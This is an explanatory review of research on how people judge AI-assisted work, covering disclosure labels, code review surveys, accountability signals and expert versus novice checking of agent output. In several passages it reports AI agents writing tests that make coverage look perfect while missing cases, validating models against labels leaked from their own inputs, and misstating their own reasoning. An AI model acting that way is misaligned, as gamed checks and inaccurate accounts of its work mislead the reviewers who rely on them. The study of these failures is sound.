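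In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on AI-authorship labels mixed, although most reviewers in their own survey reported less initial trust in AI-authored changes. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which 37 students accepted code labelled as machine-written slightly less often than code labelled as human-written. The supposed machine author was an automated repair tool that predates today's coding agents.

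None of these experiments varied the reviewers' expertise, but a survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), compared respondents with different amounts of code review experience. Respondents were less willing to accept code without further explanation if AI had generated it, even when the code had passed its automated tests. The survey found no evidence that this reluctance varied with experience. However, it asked respondents what they would do, and it always asked about AI-generated code second, which may have exaggerated the difference.

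### Readers who have to guess

Many AI-assisted documents carry no label, so readers decide for themselves whether AI was involved. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning judged abstracts of machine learning papers. Each abstract was either the original, a version edited by a language model, or one the model had written from the full paper. About half of the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess.

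Participants guessed correctly 35 times out of 98, about the rate expected by chance with three options. They mistook 20 of the 33 fully AI-generated abstracts for human work, and one participant credited such an abstract to "a well educated researcher". All participants had used language models, and most said they knew them well. That familiarity may have helped little because abstracts are short and follow a standard form, which leaves fewer clues.

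Akpinar and colleagues conclude that readers' beliefs about AI involvement shaped their ratings even when those beliefs were wrong, but their experiment gives only weak support to the idea that believed involvement matters more than actual involvement. Readers rated the abstracts they believed to be human-written as engaging and concise, but rated the ones they believed to be fully generated as slightly clearer (0.59 against 0.53 on a scale from −2 to 2). Only ten guesses fell into the fully generated category. Trust didn't vary reliably with what readers believed. The researchers also acknowledge that readers may have decided a person wrote an abstract because they enjoyed it.

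The evidence on disclosure is stronger because the researchers chose at random whom to tell that AI was involved. The table shows average trust on the same scale.

| Type of abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the authors, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written entirely by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

After disclosure, average trust in fully generated abstracts rose by only 0.03 points, which doesn't support the paper's claim that disclosure increased trust even in fully generated text. That change was significantly different from zero in one group but not in the other. Trust rose substantially only when readers learned that a person had written the abstract or its first version.

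Disclosure also affected which abstracts people preferred. Shown all three versions side by side, 55% of the informed readers chose the AI-edited one, while the uninformed readers had no clear preference. These experts may have seen AI editing as a good use of the technology, though in many other settings admitting to AI use lowers trust in the person who admits it. The researchers point out that many participants strongly favoured disclosure, and the study had no comparison group from outside machine learning.

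The written comments suggest another benefit of disclosure. Readers who had to guess the origin often looked for signs of AI in the style, while those who knew it more often asked for numbers and specific results. If this pattern holds more widely, a label could help experts focus on the content instead of trying to work out whether AI was involved.

An AI label can make the general public's judgments less accurate. In an online experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts about food and health, all written by GPT-4. Half the posts were correct and half were false, and some, chosen at random, carried a red label disclosing that AI wrote them. The label lowered credibility ratings for correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised them for false ones. The researchers suggest that some readers see AI as objective, which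 may make false claims that sound factual more believable, and that readers may also expect AI to explain things less well than a human expert.

Taking participants' prior knowledge into account didn't change that result. This doesn't show that experts would react the same way, because the researchers measured knowledge with a single question and didn't report whether more knowledgeable participants responded differently to the notice. The experiment also used only eight posts on two topics.

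### What different professions want to know

Readers may not learn what they want to know from a label that only discloses whether someone used AI. In the interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed, what AI put at risk for scientists was most often provenance, meaning who can stand behind the work. For other workers, it was more often voice, meaning whether the words still express the person who sends them.

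| Group | Provenance at issue | Voice at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| General workforce | 44.2% | 66.4% |
| Creative professionals | 22.4% | 56.8% |

Scientists also did the most to protect provenance, for example by checking citations. The researchers counted nine cases of scientists protecting it for every case of them letting it become unclear. The ratio was 1.2 to 1 in the general workforce and 0.5 to 1 among creative professionals, though the last figure is based on 28 cases. Van Nuenen and colleagues think that people defend whatever their field treats as the basis of credibility. Scientists need evidence that others can check, while many other workers depend on a personal style to show clients and colleagues that they are paying attention.

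These are differences between fields, so they don't show what happens as someone becomes more expert within one. Also, most interviewees were describing their own use of AI, and the people who receive their work may have different concerns.

One interviewee, the owner of a small handyman business, realized that the company's graphic designer was passing off AI output as her own work. The owner never confronted her but began writing instructions as if prompting the AI directly, and wondered whether to "skip the middleman". The discovery had changed the owner's view of how much judgment the designer contributed.

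Under a general disclosure rule, the designer could have labelled every image as AI-assisted without showing which decisions were hers. An early-years teacher in the interviews used AI to write daily observations for parents in her own style, based on examples she had written earlier. Parents who saw an AI label on such a note still wouldn't know how closely she had watched their child that day.

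### When a bare label informs

In most of these experiments, an ideal reader would have ignored the label. All the physicians' advice came from human experts, whatever its label, and GPT-4 wrote all the Chinese posts. Such designs can show whether people react to a label, but not whether reacting would be sensible at work, where the label may be true and AI-assisted work may be better or worse than other work.

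Bayes' rule shows when it would be sensible to trust work less because it has an AI label. Suppose again that 70% of the reports reaching a department are sound, and that 30% of the sound reports and 60% of the unsound ones carry the label. The label has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a labelled report has a 54% chance of being sound. If nearly everyone uses AI, and the label appears on 95% of sound reports and 98% of unsound ones, a labelled report has a 69% chance of being sound, close to the original 70%. Reviewers may also stop noticing a label that appears on nearly everything, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about code.

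A reader can't tell from domain expertise alone how often an AI system is wrong. A radiologist who knows a great deal about lungs still has to learn a particular system's error rate from its record, or from cases where she can check its answers. Experts have an advantage because they recognise more of the errors, but a few memorable mistakes can also give them too low an opinion of a system that is usually right.

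A label can also be useful by changing how someone checks the work, even if it barely changes the odds that the work is sound. If the heat pump specialist learns that AI produced the market estimate, she might look for double-counted revenue. The junior analyst may also become suspicious, but she doesn't know what to look for. She could end up trusting every AI-assisted report a little less without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

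Even a specialist would need more than a single label to know what the AI did. A code change can combine a human-designed structure, AI-generated code and tests, and later human repairs, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that one label for the whole change hides this mixture. On the cover of a thirty-page market analysis, "AI-assisted" could mean that an AI system estimated the size of the market or that it corrected the spelling.

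## Why do reviewers look for a person who answers for the work?

Readers who learn little from an AI label can ask about the person behind the work instead. The department head in the heat pump example, who couldn't judge the analysis himself, asked whether the employee would defend her numbers in front of the board. People who can judge the content also want to know who answers for it. The best evidence of this comes from code review.

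### Less trust at every level of experience

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. Almost half had reviewed code for more than seven years, and about a third for three years or less. Respondents answered matched questions about changes written by people and changes generated mainly by AI. Before inspecting the code, 52.7% had high or very high trust in human-authored changes, compared with 15.5% for AI-authored ones. 64.9% of respondents rated AI-authored changes lower than human-authored ones, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated AI-authored changes higher.

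Years of experience did not predict this gap. The typical respondent rated AI-authored changes one step lower in every experience group. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which draws on the same survey, reports a correlation of 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.17) between review experience and the extra reluctance to accept unexplained AI-generated code, so any steady rise or fall with experience is probably small. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored changes had a slightly smaller trust gap (correlation −0.13, p = 0.05), but two other tests showed no reliable difference.

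Years of experience are a poor measure of domain expertise. A beginner may distrust AI-generated code because of what she has heard, and a veteran may distrust it just as much because she has found errors in it.

Experienced and inexperienced reviewers might also rely on different signals. Rahman and colleagues modeled how respondents' backgrounds related to which individual signals they chose, but their article gives no results by experience. The nearest evidence is in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which found no reliable link between reviewers' experience and the new habits they described, such as running the code themselves or asking who will own it. The statistical tests had limited power, so the survey may have missed differences between the two groups.

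### The author's record and the prompter's expertise

Respondents selected every signal that influenced their initial trust. Some options applied to only one kind of change. The "prompter" is the person who instructed the AI system.

| Signal | Human-authored changes | AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Author's track record | 77.9% | – |
| Author's experience level | 59.6% | – |
| Prompter's expertise | – | 57.5% |
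| AI tool's reputation | – | 32.3% |
| Author's or prompter's familiarity with that part of the program | 72.5% | 44.1% |
| Size of the change | 45.0% | 57.7% |

A submitter's track record helps reviewers judge new code because the same person wrote the code. If an AI system wrote it, the record mostly shows how well the submitter programs, which is weaker evidence of how well she instructed the system and checked the result. Respondents still looked to the person more often than to the tool. One likely reason is that a tool has the same reputation for every change it produces, so its reputation can't help a reviewer tell good changes from bad ones.

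Size probably matters more because a reviewer can check a small change completely, without having to trust anyone. The drop in familiarity's importance is harder to interpret because the question referred to the author in one version and the prompter in the other. Respondents also selected fewer signals for AI-authored changes, an average of 3.76 compared with 4.33.

### Why passing tests convinced fewer reviewers

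Rahman and colleagues also asked what most often convinces reviewers they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-authored changes, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-authored changes, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. Forty-four respondents switched from tests to their own reasoning, while six switched in the other direction.

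Reviewers still used tests to look for problems. When checking complicated logic, 65.0% would run or inspect the tests for AI-authored code, compared with 52.1% for human-authored code. But they were less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve a change. An AI system may have written the tests along with the code, and its tests can repeat the assumption that made the code wrong. The data-science agent in Ma and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when it scored its model against a label built from the model's own inputs. One reviewer in the survey complained that AI writes tests that miss important cases "while making coverage look perfect".

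Only someone who understands the code can work out which cases are critical, so respondents had moved towards a signal that requires a lot of domain expertise. A beginner who reasons through the code may overlook the one case that fails and still feel as sure as an expert. The survey recorded what convinced people but didn't measure how often they were right.

Respondents were also stricter about remaining doubts when AI had written the change. They imagined a part of a change that was probably not wrong but that they couldn't verify in the time they had. If a person had written it, 44.7% would ask for specific evidence, and 19.4% would block the change until someone resolved the doubt. If AI had written it, the share who would block the change rose to 43.9%, and the share who would approve it and document the uncertainty fell from 19.8% to 5.5%.

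Reviewers may look for such a person partly because they expect to learn less from questioning someone who prompted an AI. When the logic is complicated, 70.9% would ask a human author to clarify it, but only 50.0% would ask a prompter. A prompter may never have considered why a particular line is there, which an author can usually explain.

### What a reviewer wants from an accountable person

Reviewers' technical reasons for stopping a review were nearly the same whether a human or an AI wrote the change. For example, 47.7% would stop over missing or weak tests in a human-authored change, and 46.9% would in an AI-authored one. But the share who would stop because it was unclear who owned the change doubled, from 14.6% for human-authored changes to 29.3% for AI-authored ones.

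Respondents also chose the information that would most help them before a review. A statement from the submitter, "I can explain and maintain this change", was chosen by 16.3% for human-authored changes and 33.9% for AI-authored ones. The name of a maintenance owner was chosen by 13.8% for human-authored changes and 12.6% for AI-authored ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that reviewers want evidence that someone has accepted responsibility for the particular change, and that a name alone doesn't provide it. These results fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because both options were in the same list, and respondents who chose the statement may have felt less need for the name.

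Reviewers can see what code does, but they often have to ask someone why it should do that. They may also need that person months later, if the code breaks. Of the 158 respondents who described AI-authored changes as harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented constraints or earlier design decisions. Another 29.7% mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether the submitter understood the change.

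Reviewers also care about who does the work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 57.0% of the 128 respondents with usable answers about effort said they put more into a review when the contributor had visibly put effort into the change. One described careless submitters as "treating the reviewer as a human debugger". This part of the demand for accountability is about fairness, and reviewers could make it even when they believe the code is correct.

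Reviewers seem to have a similar preference when they don't know the contributor. When asked which signals make a newcomer's AI-authored change credible, 82.4% of reviewers gave high importance to a professional response to initial feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing. Only 23.4% gave high importance to an active profile on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and 21.3% to a stated intention to keep contributing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* explains this with the theory of costly signals. Anyone can promise to keep contributing, but it is hard to answer a reviewer's questions well without understanding the change.

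AI systems can also respond to feedback, which may make it easier for contributors to answer reviewers without understanding the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study at Google in which developers used machine-generated edits to deal with 7.5% of reviewers' comments. If a contributor can paste each question into an AI system and return a good answer, the reviewer learns less from the exchange about what the contributor understands.

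These are self-reports, and Singh and colleagues' experiment did not find support for an effect of an AI label on actual decisions. The survey's fixed question order may also have exaggerated the contrast, and respondents may have imagined larger or riskier changes when asked about AI-authored ones.

The sample was also self-selected, so people with strong opinions about AI-generated code may be overrepresented. The researchers collected 3,873 public email addresses, also advertised on LinkedIn, and received 239 usable responses. The shifts from tests to reasoning and towards blocking are among the more dependable results because those options were worded identically in both versions, but about half of the respondents gave the same answer for both kinds of change.

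### Readers who cannot check the work

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied people who could not check the advice they received. Their 157 online participants played students planning their courses for a new semester with help from an academic advisor. Some advisors worked alone, some asked an AI assistant to verify the plan, and some had an AI assistant that monitored the session automatically.

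In about half of the sessions, the advisor at first missed that the student had chosen an invalid course. Either she then found the problem in a rule book or the AI assistant found it, so every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The table shows how willing participants were to use the same advisor again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the advisor worked | No error | Error, later corrected |
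|---|---|---|
| Alone | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Asked AI to verify | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Errors reduced both participants' willingness to return and their trust. For advisors who worked alone, average trust fell from 84.6 to 63.9 out of 100. Participants rated advisors who had made an error lower on integrity and benevolence as well as expertise, although the error gave no obvious reason to doubt the advisor's honesty or goodwill.

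The way the advisor used AI had no reliable effect. The loss after an error appeared smaller when AI was involved, especially when it monitored the session automatically, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so AI may still reduce the loss slightly.

Participants trusted the AI assistant about equally whether it had corrected the advisor's error or had found nothing to correct. The study's design may partly explain this, since the AI was never wrong and gave no reasons that participants could assess.

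Kim and colleagues conclude that people still hold the human advisor responsible when AI does part of the checking, but they inferred this from measurements of trust. After seeing the advisor miss invalid courses, participants may simply have expected her to miss others. Visible correction did not protect participants' trust in her. If clients generally react like this, an advisor who finds her errors in private will keep more trust than one who corrects them in front of the client, even if both check equally well.

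Mentioning a person can also reassure readers too easily. Matveev and Matveeva (2026), in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, asked 183 Russian-speaking adults, with an average age of about 22, to read the same short text on superconductivity. One group saw no label. Another read at the end that AI had created the text, and a third read that AI had created it and a human had edited it.

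On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.6 without a label, 4.1 with the AI label and 5.4 when the label also mentioned human editing. Willingness to use or share the information followed the same pattern, at 5.3, 3.9 and 5.1. Mentioning an editor therefore removed most of the drop in both measures, although the label didn't include the editor's identity, their knowledge of physics or the extent of the editing.

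The paper slightly overstates the recovery by calling it complete. With groups of about 61 people, the reported averages are compatible with a remaining loss of up to half a point. Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The paper reports a *t* value of 0.32 for the test comparing the human-edited label with no label, but the averages and standard deviations in the same table give about 1.2. Neither value is significant, and the difference between the two AI labels is too large to be due to this inconsistency.

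Matveev and Matveeva recruited through channels aimed at students of a physics institute and a linguistics university in Moscow. They don't report whether people who knew more physics responded differently to the labels. A physicist could have judged the text for herself, so the mention of an editor might have mattered less to her, but that is a guess. A reader who can't judge the text can't tell whether an editor checked every claim or only corrected the spelling.

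### What people do before they sign

The same person can edit for both accuracy and appearance. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Twelve were owners or founders, and most dealt directly with clients, who would blame them for mistakes. At the time, many of the participants had been using generative AI for less than a year.

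Most of the important effort went into making drafts defensible enough to send to a client, which Abdulhamid and colleagues call *release work*, rather than into producing them. At a law firm, a librarian compared legislation with the official gazette and the government printers' records to make sure Parliament hadn't changed it. The partner told the team to treat AI output as a starting point and return to the statutes. A sales lead clicked on the sources an AI system had cited, found the links were dead, and searched for references that could "defend" the claims.

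Some people also decided in advance what they would not give to AI. A research and development lead at a printing company was open to having AI analyze financial data but insisted on making the financial decisions herself. This kind of limit makes it clearer that the person's name stands for the judgment, even if AI did the calculations.

Other changes made the work look more like the person's own. A business consultant put AI text into their own words until it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for people to recognize. A trainer in the power industry added material to AI-generated manuals partly to be able to "claim it". Such changes may improve a text, and the trainer had good reason to worry about plagiarism. But a client may take a personal style as evidence that the author thought through the content, when the author may only have changed the wording.

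People can also sign work they cannot check. One partner in a supplies business used AI to contribute to a joint proposal in a field where they had no deep experience, and believed the contribution went well beyond what experienced people had managed. The partner may be right, but someone who knows little about the field would struggle to judge. The trainer warned against this, saying that outside your own expertise "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

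Everyone in the study used AI regularly at work, and the researchers relied on participants' own accounts of how carefully they checked its output. The tools have also changed since 2023. Some participants complained that ChatGPT's information ended in September 2021, and dead links may be less common now. But the code reviewers surveyed three years later, when AI systems were far more capable, still asked who had checked the output and who would take responsibility for it.

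### When a name is evidence of checking

Accountability signals are supposed to show that a person both *vouches* for the work, claiming to have checked and understood it, and takes the *blame*, agreeing to bear the consequences if it turns out to be wrong. But a person can sign work and accept the blame without vouching for it.

Someone who checks reports before signing them should sign sound ones more often than unsound ones. If a specialist checks as well as the invented expert did earlier, she signs 90% of the sound reports and 20% of the unsound ones, and her signature raises the chance that a report is sound from 70% to 91%. If a colleague signs every report, his signature leaves the chance at 70%.

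Now suppose their department threatens to punish anyone who signs an unsound report. The colleague becomes nervous and signs only half of the reports he receives. If he can't tell sound reports from unsound ones, he will sign half of each, and readers will still learn nothing from his signature. The threat makes his signature more informative only if it leads him to check the reports and he knows enough to find the errors, or if it leads him to ask someone who does.

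Readers often don't know which kind of signer they are dealing with. If half of signers check like the specialist and the other half sign everything, together they sign 95% of sound reports and 60% of unsound ones. A signature then raises the chance that a report is sound to 79%. If only one signer in ten checks, the figure is 72%. AI assistance could reduce the share of signers who check by letting more people submit work they don't understand. Signatures would then become weaker evidence that a report is sound, much as polish did.

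Having someone to blame still gives a reader a person to go to when a problem appears, and over the years careful signers can build better records than careless ones. But this works only if errors come to light and people trace them to the right person. Software often fails visibly, but an inflated estimate of the Polish heat pump market may influence an investment for years before anyone notices, and by then the employee may have left. The experiment with course advisors also suggests that people may lose trust in the human in front of them after an error even if the overall process worked, so willingness to take the blame is weak evidence of a good process.

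If the employee has traced the market size to its sources and knows whose revenue it includes, her yes to the department head is therefore evidence about the report. If she is only confident that the board won't ask, he learns only whom to call if the number turns out to be wrong. He could ask her which figures she checked and what she compared them with, which would at least show whether she had a specific answer. The heat pump specialist, who knows that a fluent answer can still be wrong, could also ask whether the total includes both manufacturers' and installers' revenue.

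## How do experts and novices check AI-assisted work?

The code reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they prefer to reason through AI-generated code themselves, but a survey can't show how people do this or how well. Ma and colleagues watched people try it on the data-science hiring test in which participants and an AI agent had to predict which employees would leave a firm.

The participants were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers at one large technology company. Each had 30 minutes and thought aloud while working with GitHub Copilot's agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Real job candidates had several days for the test and no AI. Participants rated their own experience and confidence in seven data-science skills, and the researchers counted the eight highest-scoring participants as experts: all five data scientists, two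 product managers and one software engineer.

### How label leakage works

The instructions said that the data did not record who had left, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to invent a substitute. Suppose the agent decides that employees who work more than ten hours a week in the evenings count as leavers. It then gives the model evening hours as an input and asks it to predict who leaves. Data scientists call this *label leakage*, because the inputs already contain the answer (the "label"). Here is an invented example with four employees:

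| Evening hours | Agent's label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| 12 | Left | Left | Left |
| 4 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| 2 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |

The model has only learned to reproduce the ten-hour rule. Its predictions match the agent's label every time, so the notebook shows 100% accuracy, but they are correct for only two of the four employees. Nobody can see the errors from the notebook because the data don't include the last column.

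An agent might combine several variables into a risk score, use the score to create the label, and then remove only the score from the inputs. The graders counted this as leakage too, because the model can still reconstruct the score from those variables. They accepted models that used data from earlier weeks to predict the label in a later week.

Five of the 20 participants did not produce a trained model. Of the 15 who did, 11 (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices) had label leakage and did not notice it. The other two novices produced models without the flaw, but no novice showed awareness of the problem when interviewed afterwards. A colleague who received one of those two notebooks could have trusted this part of it, but would have been wrong to conclude that its author understood the danger. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, recognized the problem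 or had deliberately avoided it.

Earlier research suggests one reason experts miss such errors. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study in which Gu and colleagues observed 22 professional analysts checking analyses made by AI. The analysts began by asking what the tool had done, and waited until something looked wrong before examining whether the result made sense. An analyst who works this way has no reason to question an accuracy of 90%, because it looks like good news. To catch the error, she would have to know that resignations are hard to predict and find such a high score suspicious.

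### Finishing the task or understanding it

Four of the eight experts began by exploring the data and dividing the task into parts, but only one of the 12 novices did. Half of the novices pasted the whole assignment into the agent, as did three experts. The two groups also reviewed the agent's work differently:

| How participants reviewed the work | Experts | Novices | Average completeness | Average validity |
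|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticized it and redirected the agent | 4 | 0 | 16% | 62% |
| Asked the agent questions | 1 | 5 | 46% | 53% |
| Looked over the surface | 3 | 6 | 79% | 52% |

One more novice declined to have the agent build anything. Completeness is how much of the required output the notebook contained, such as working code and example predictions. Validity is whether the analysis was sound, including how it dealt with the missing label. The participants who reviewed most critically finished very little, and their work was only about ten percentage points more valid.

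Expertise made a larger difference to what participants understood about their models than to the quality of their notebooks. On questions about how the model worked, such as which variables it used and where its label came from, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices. Experts' notebooks scored only 9 points higher on validity (59% against 50%), and novices' notebooks scored about 15 points higher on completeness. Someone who saw only the notebooks would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

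Experts' understanding scores also varied widely, and three of the eight scored zero. One expert handed the whole task to three sub-agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, adding that he usually worked this way. His expertise could help him understand the work only if he reviewed it.

Participants who understood their work well had completed 30.4% of the task on average, compared with 76.1% for the others (p = 0.015). Two designers finished the whole task but scored zero on understanding, while an expert data scientist completed 12.5% of the notebook and answered every question correctly.

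The time limit probably caused part of this trade-off. With several days, the experts might have finished, and some novices might have gone back to find out what the agent had done. People who had built less also had less to explain. Ma and colleagues call their findings hypothesis-generating, which is fair for a study of 20 people who rated their own expertise and worked on one task. The difference in understanding is large enough to take seriously, but the difference in validity could easily be due to chance.

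Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI agents were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Experts also tended to trust the agent more, so their skill may explain some of that confidence. Even so, if a manager asks employees how sure they are of an AI-assisted analysis, their answers may mostly reflect how much they trust AI.

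Asking a user how closely she supervised the agent may not help much either. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the task than they had said they usually are, and none was more involved. The experts' descriptions were about right on average. But the question was about their normal work, and some may have behaved differently because the task was unfamiliar.

### Reading without finding the errors

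Some novices tried hard to check the work. One designer tried to read the agent's output line by line. Another said she could not "really pick out issues" but would keep reading. Both scored 38% for validity. Two other novices used AI to check the work. One had agents criticize each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete but had label leakage. The requirements were to provide a model and its accuracy, so a flawed model could meet them.

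Participants then reviewed a plan and a finished analysis of how employees use Copilot, this time without AI. The researchers had planted eight defects in the two documents. Fourteen of the 20 participants noticed that the analysis left out employees who never used Copilot, which makes it impossible to calculate what share of employees use it. Twelve objected that the analysis relied on a single measure of use.

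No one found either of the two defects that required comparing the text with the code or the results. In one, the text described a cleaning step that the code didn't perform. In the other, the text explained what a high or a negative correlation between Copilot use and working habits would mean but omitted the actual finding. The correlations were about −0.005, so there was essentially no relationship. Only three participants noticed that a chart's scale made these tiny correlations look very different from each other.

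The experts missed both defects too, so they may be better at judging a method described in the text than at checking whether the author followed it. They had 30 minutes for the two reviews and didn't have to run the code. More time might have helped, but a busy specialist reading a market report works under similar limits.

Experts do better when the text is short and the error is something they would notice anyway. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), six physicians edited discharge notes drafted by a language model. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. With only six physicians and one such error, the link to experience could be a coincidence.

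### What experts and novices ask for

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI systems at work, including six doctors who made the final decision themselves. The more expert doctors wanted short signals to quickly support or challenge their own judgment, while less experienced doctors needed fuller explanations to help them learn to reason through a case.

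One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when it might miss a bleed, for instance because of the scan's slice thickness or because the scan differed from the software's training images. He could then look more closely at that scan himself. A trainee with the same warning would know the software might be wrong but might not be able to tell whether it was. Another doctor had found such tools too opaque to learn from during her training, and she learned to use them only after developing her own judgment in other ways.

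This contrast comes from a handful of doctors. People's needs also depended on what they had to do with the AI's output. Bankers in the same study had to explain a system's loan decisions to customers, so they wanted reasons they could pass on. An expert may need a full explanation for a client even if she needs only a brief warning herself.

*Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast among 18 people who tried AI4OSN, a tool for collecting and analyzing social media posts. Half had used such data in academic research, and nearly all used AI every week. Participants sorted posts by relevance to a topic, then compared their decisions with those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both old models by 2026.

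Experienced researchers and novices both started by looking for keywords. The experienced researchers then tended to apply more structured criteria based on the subject, while the novices relied more on intuition and personal familiarity. When asked what would increase their trust in the AI, the experienced researchers mentioned accuracy, reliability and familiarity with the workflow. The novices mostly asked for explanations, and a few wanted confirmation from experts or people they trusted.

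Four of the experienced researchers also wanted figures, references or reasoning, which makes the contrast less clear. The paper is also inconsistent about how many participants discussed what affects their trust. Its text implies at least 17, but its table of interview themes lists 14.

Wang and colleagues also report that when the AI disagreed with a decision, novices changed it 19.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for experienced researchers. A few individuals account for most of this gap, since the medians calculated from the paper's data are 12.5% for novices and 10.5% for experienced researchers. The study doesn't show who was right, because it had no correct answers to compare the decisions with.

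People who can judge an AI tool's answers can track how often it is right, so they have little need for a long explanation each time. Those who can't judge the answers have no such record, which may be why they ask for reasons instead. But the AI also writes the reasons, and they may be no better at judging those. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI whether or not it was right.

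How people use a tool may also reveal less about their expertise than its designers expect. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, experts mostly used it to confirm their answers and were more likely to recognize its errors, while novices used it to learn about the subject. The novices' questions were longer and contained more jargon than the experts', because novices often copied the wording of the exam. An assistant that guessed users' expertise from their questions could have given the novices brief, technical answers suited to experts.

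### Testing the tool and limiting its role

People can also check a tool before they rely on its output, or use it only where mistakes would do little harm. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports both approaches among 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students. The participants thought aloud while using AI tools to find papers, summarize them and develop research questions.

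One climate scientist compared the AI's claims with established facts and asked the system for its reasoning. He hoped to build trust by "seeing how the system is actually working." Comparing claims with established facts is the stronger check, because an AI system's account of its reasoning is also AI output and may not describe what the system did. A developer in a separate interview study estimated that his coding agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that he couldn't tell when this happened.

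Other participants compared the output with their own past work. One judged a set of plots by comparing the number of data points and the error bars with those in her earlier projects. Eight of the 15 participants checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. These checks catch invented references but can miss real ones that are irrelevant. One neuroscientist said of such a reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

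Participants were also more inclined to trust a paper if they knew its authors' work. If they didn't, they looked at the methods, the number of citations and the journal. Someone new to the field would have had to rely on those three signals.

Ten of the 15 participants limited AI to low-stakes work, such as organizing papers or getting an overview of a subject, and made the important judgments themselves. This saves them from checking everything, but only if they can tell which tasks are low-stakes. Even collecting papers can change the conclusion if the search leaves out the main opposing study. One participant complained that he couldn't understand why a tool had chosen the papers it added.

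Some participants worried that students would be less able to recognize such problems, but Gautam and colleagues had no novice group for comparison. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), however, junior software developers said in interviews that they decided whether to use AI by asking whether they could check the result, and that they were especially careful because mistakes had worse consequences for them. The participants' worry and the developers' accounts may both be right. Beginners can avoid tasks they know they can't check, but the novices in the hiring test had no sign that anything needed checking.

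### When there is too much to read

Reviewing long work takes much more than recognizing errors on sight. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that finding subtle bugs in an experiment's code, including data leakage, takes the same expertise as writing the code. A reviewer also has to reconstruct the reasoning the author developed while doing the work. This takes more effort when the work is longer and more of its steps depend on each other, since an error in an early step can spread to later ones.

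Expertise can help a reviewer choose which claims to check when she can't check them all. Suppose the heat pump report contains 100 claims, one of which is seriously wrong, and each takes four minutes to check. A reviewer with an hour can check 15. If she picks them at random and always recognizes the error when she checks the claim containing it, she has a 15% chance of finding it. A specialist might recognize 20 of the claims as the kind where serious errors usually occur. If she spends the hour checking 15 of those, her chance is 75% if the error is among the 20 and zero if it is elsewhere.

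Now suppose that five such reports arrive and she still has only an hour. She can check three claims in each, so her chance of finding the error in any one report falls to 15%. That is still five times the 3% chance of a reviewer who picks claims at random, but she will probably miss the error. If it is outside the 20 claims she considers risky, she won't find it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 13 of whom had been programming for at least seven years. The developers said that agents produced a lot of code, and that they understood it less well than code they had written themselves. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. Whenever an agent fixed something, they felt they had to review all the code again because the agent might have changed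 other parts.

They therefore took shortcuts. Several assumed the agent had followed its plan, so a sensible plan made them think better of the code. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Most rarely watched the agent work. Judging a plan takes expertise, so reading one may feel like a thorough review. But the reviewers in Ma and colleagues' exercise also failed to notice that the code and the text disagreed.

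One developer in the same study read and approved every line. Colleagues made decisions based on his explanations of the code, so he had to know exactly how it worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Both were experienced, and how much they checked seems to have depended more on what would happen if the code was wrong than on their experience. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed only heavy users of agents, so they can't say how novices would have coped. Twelve of the participants worked at the same company as the researchers.

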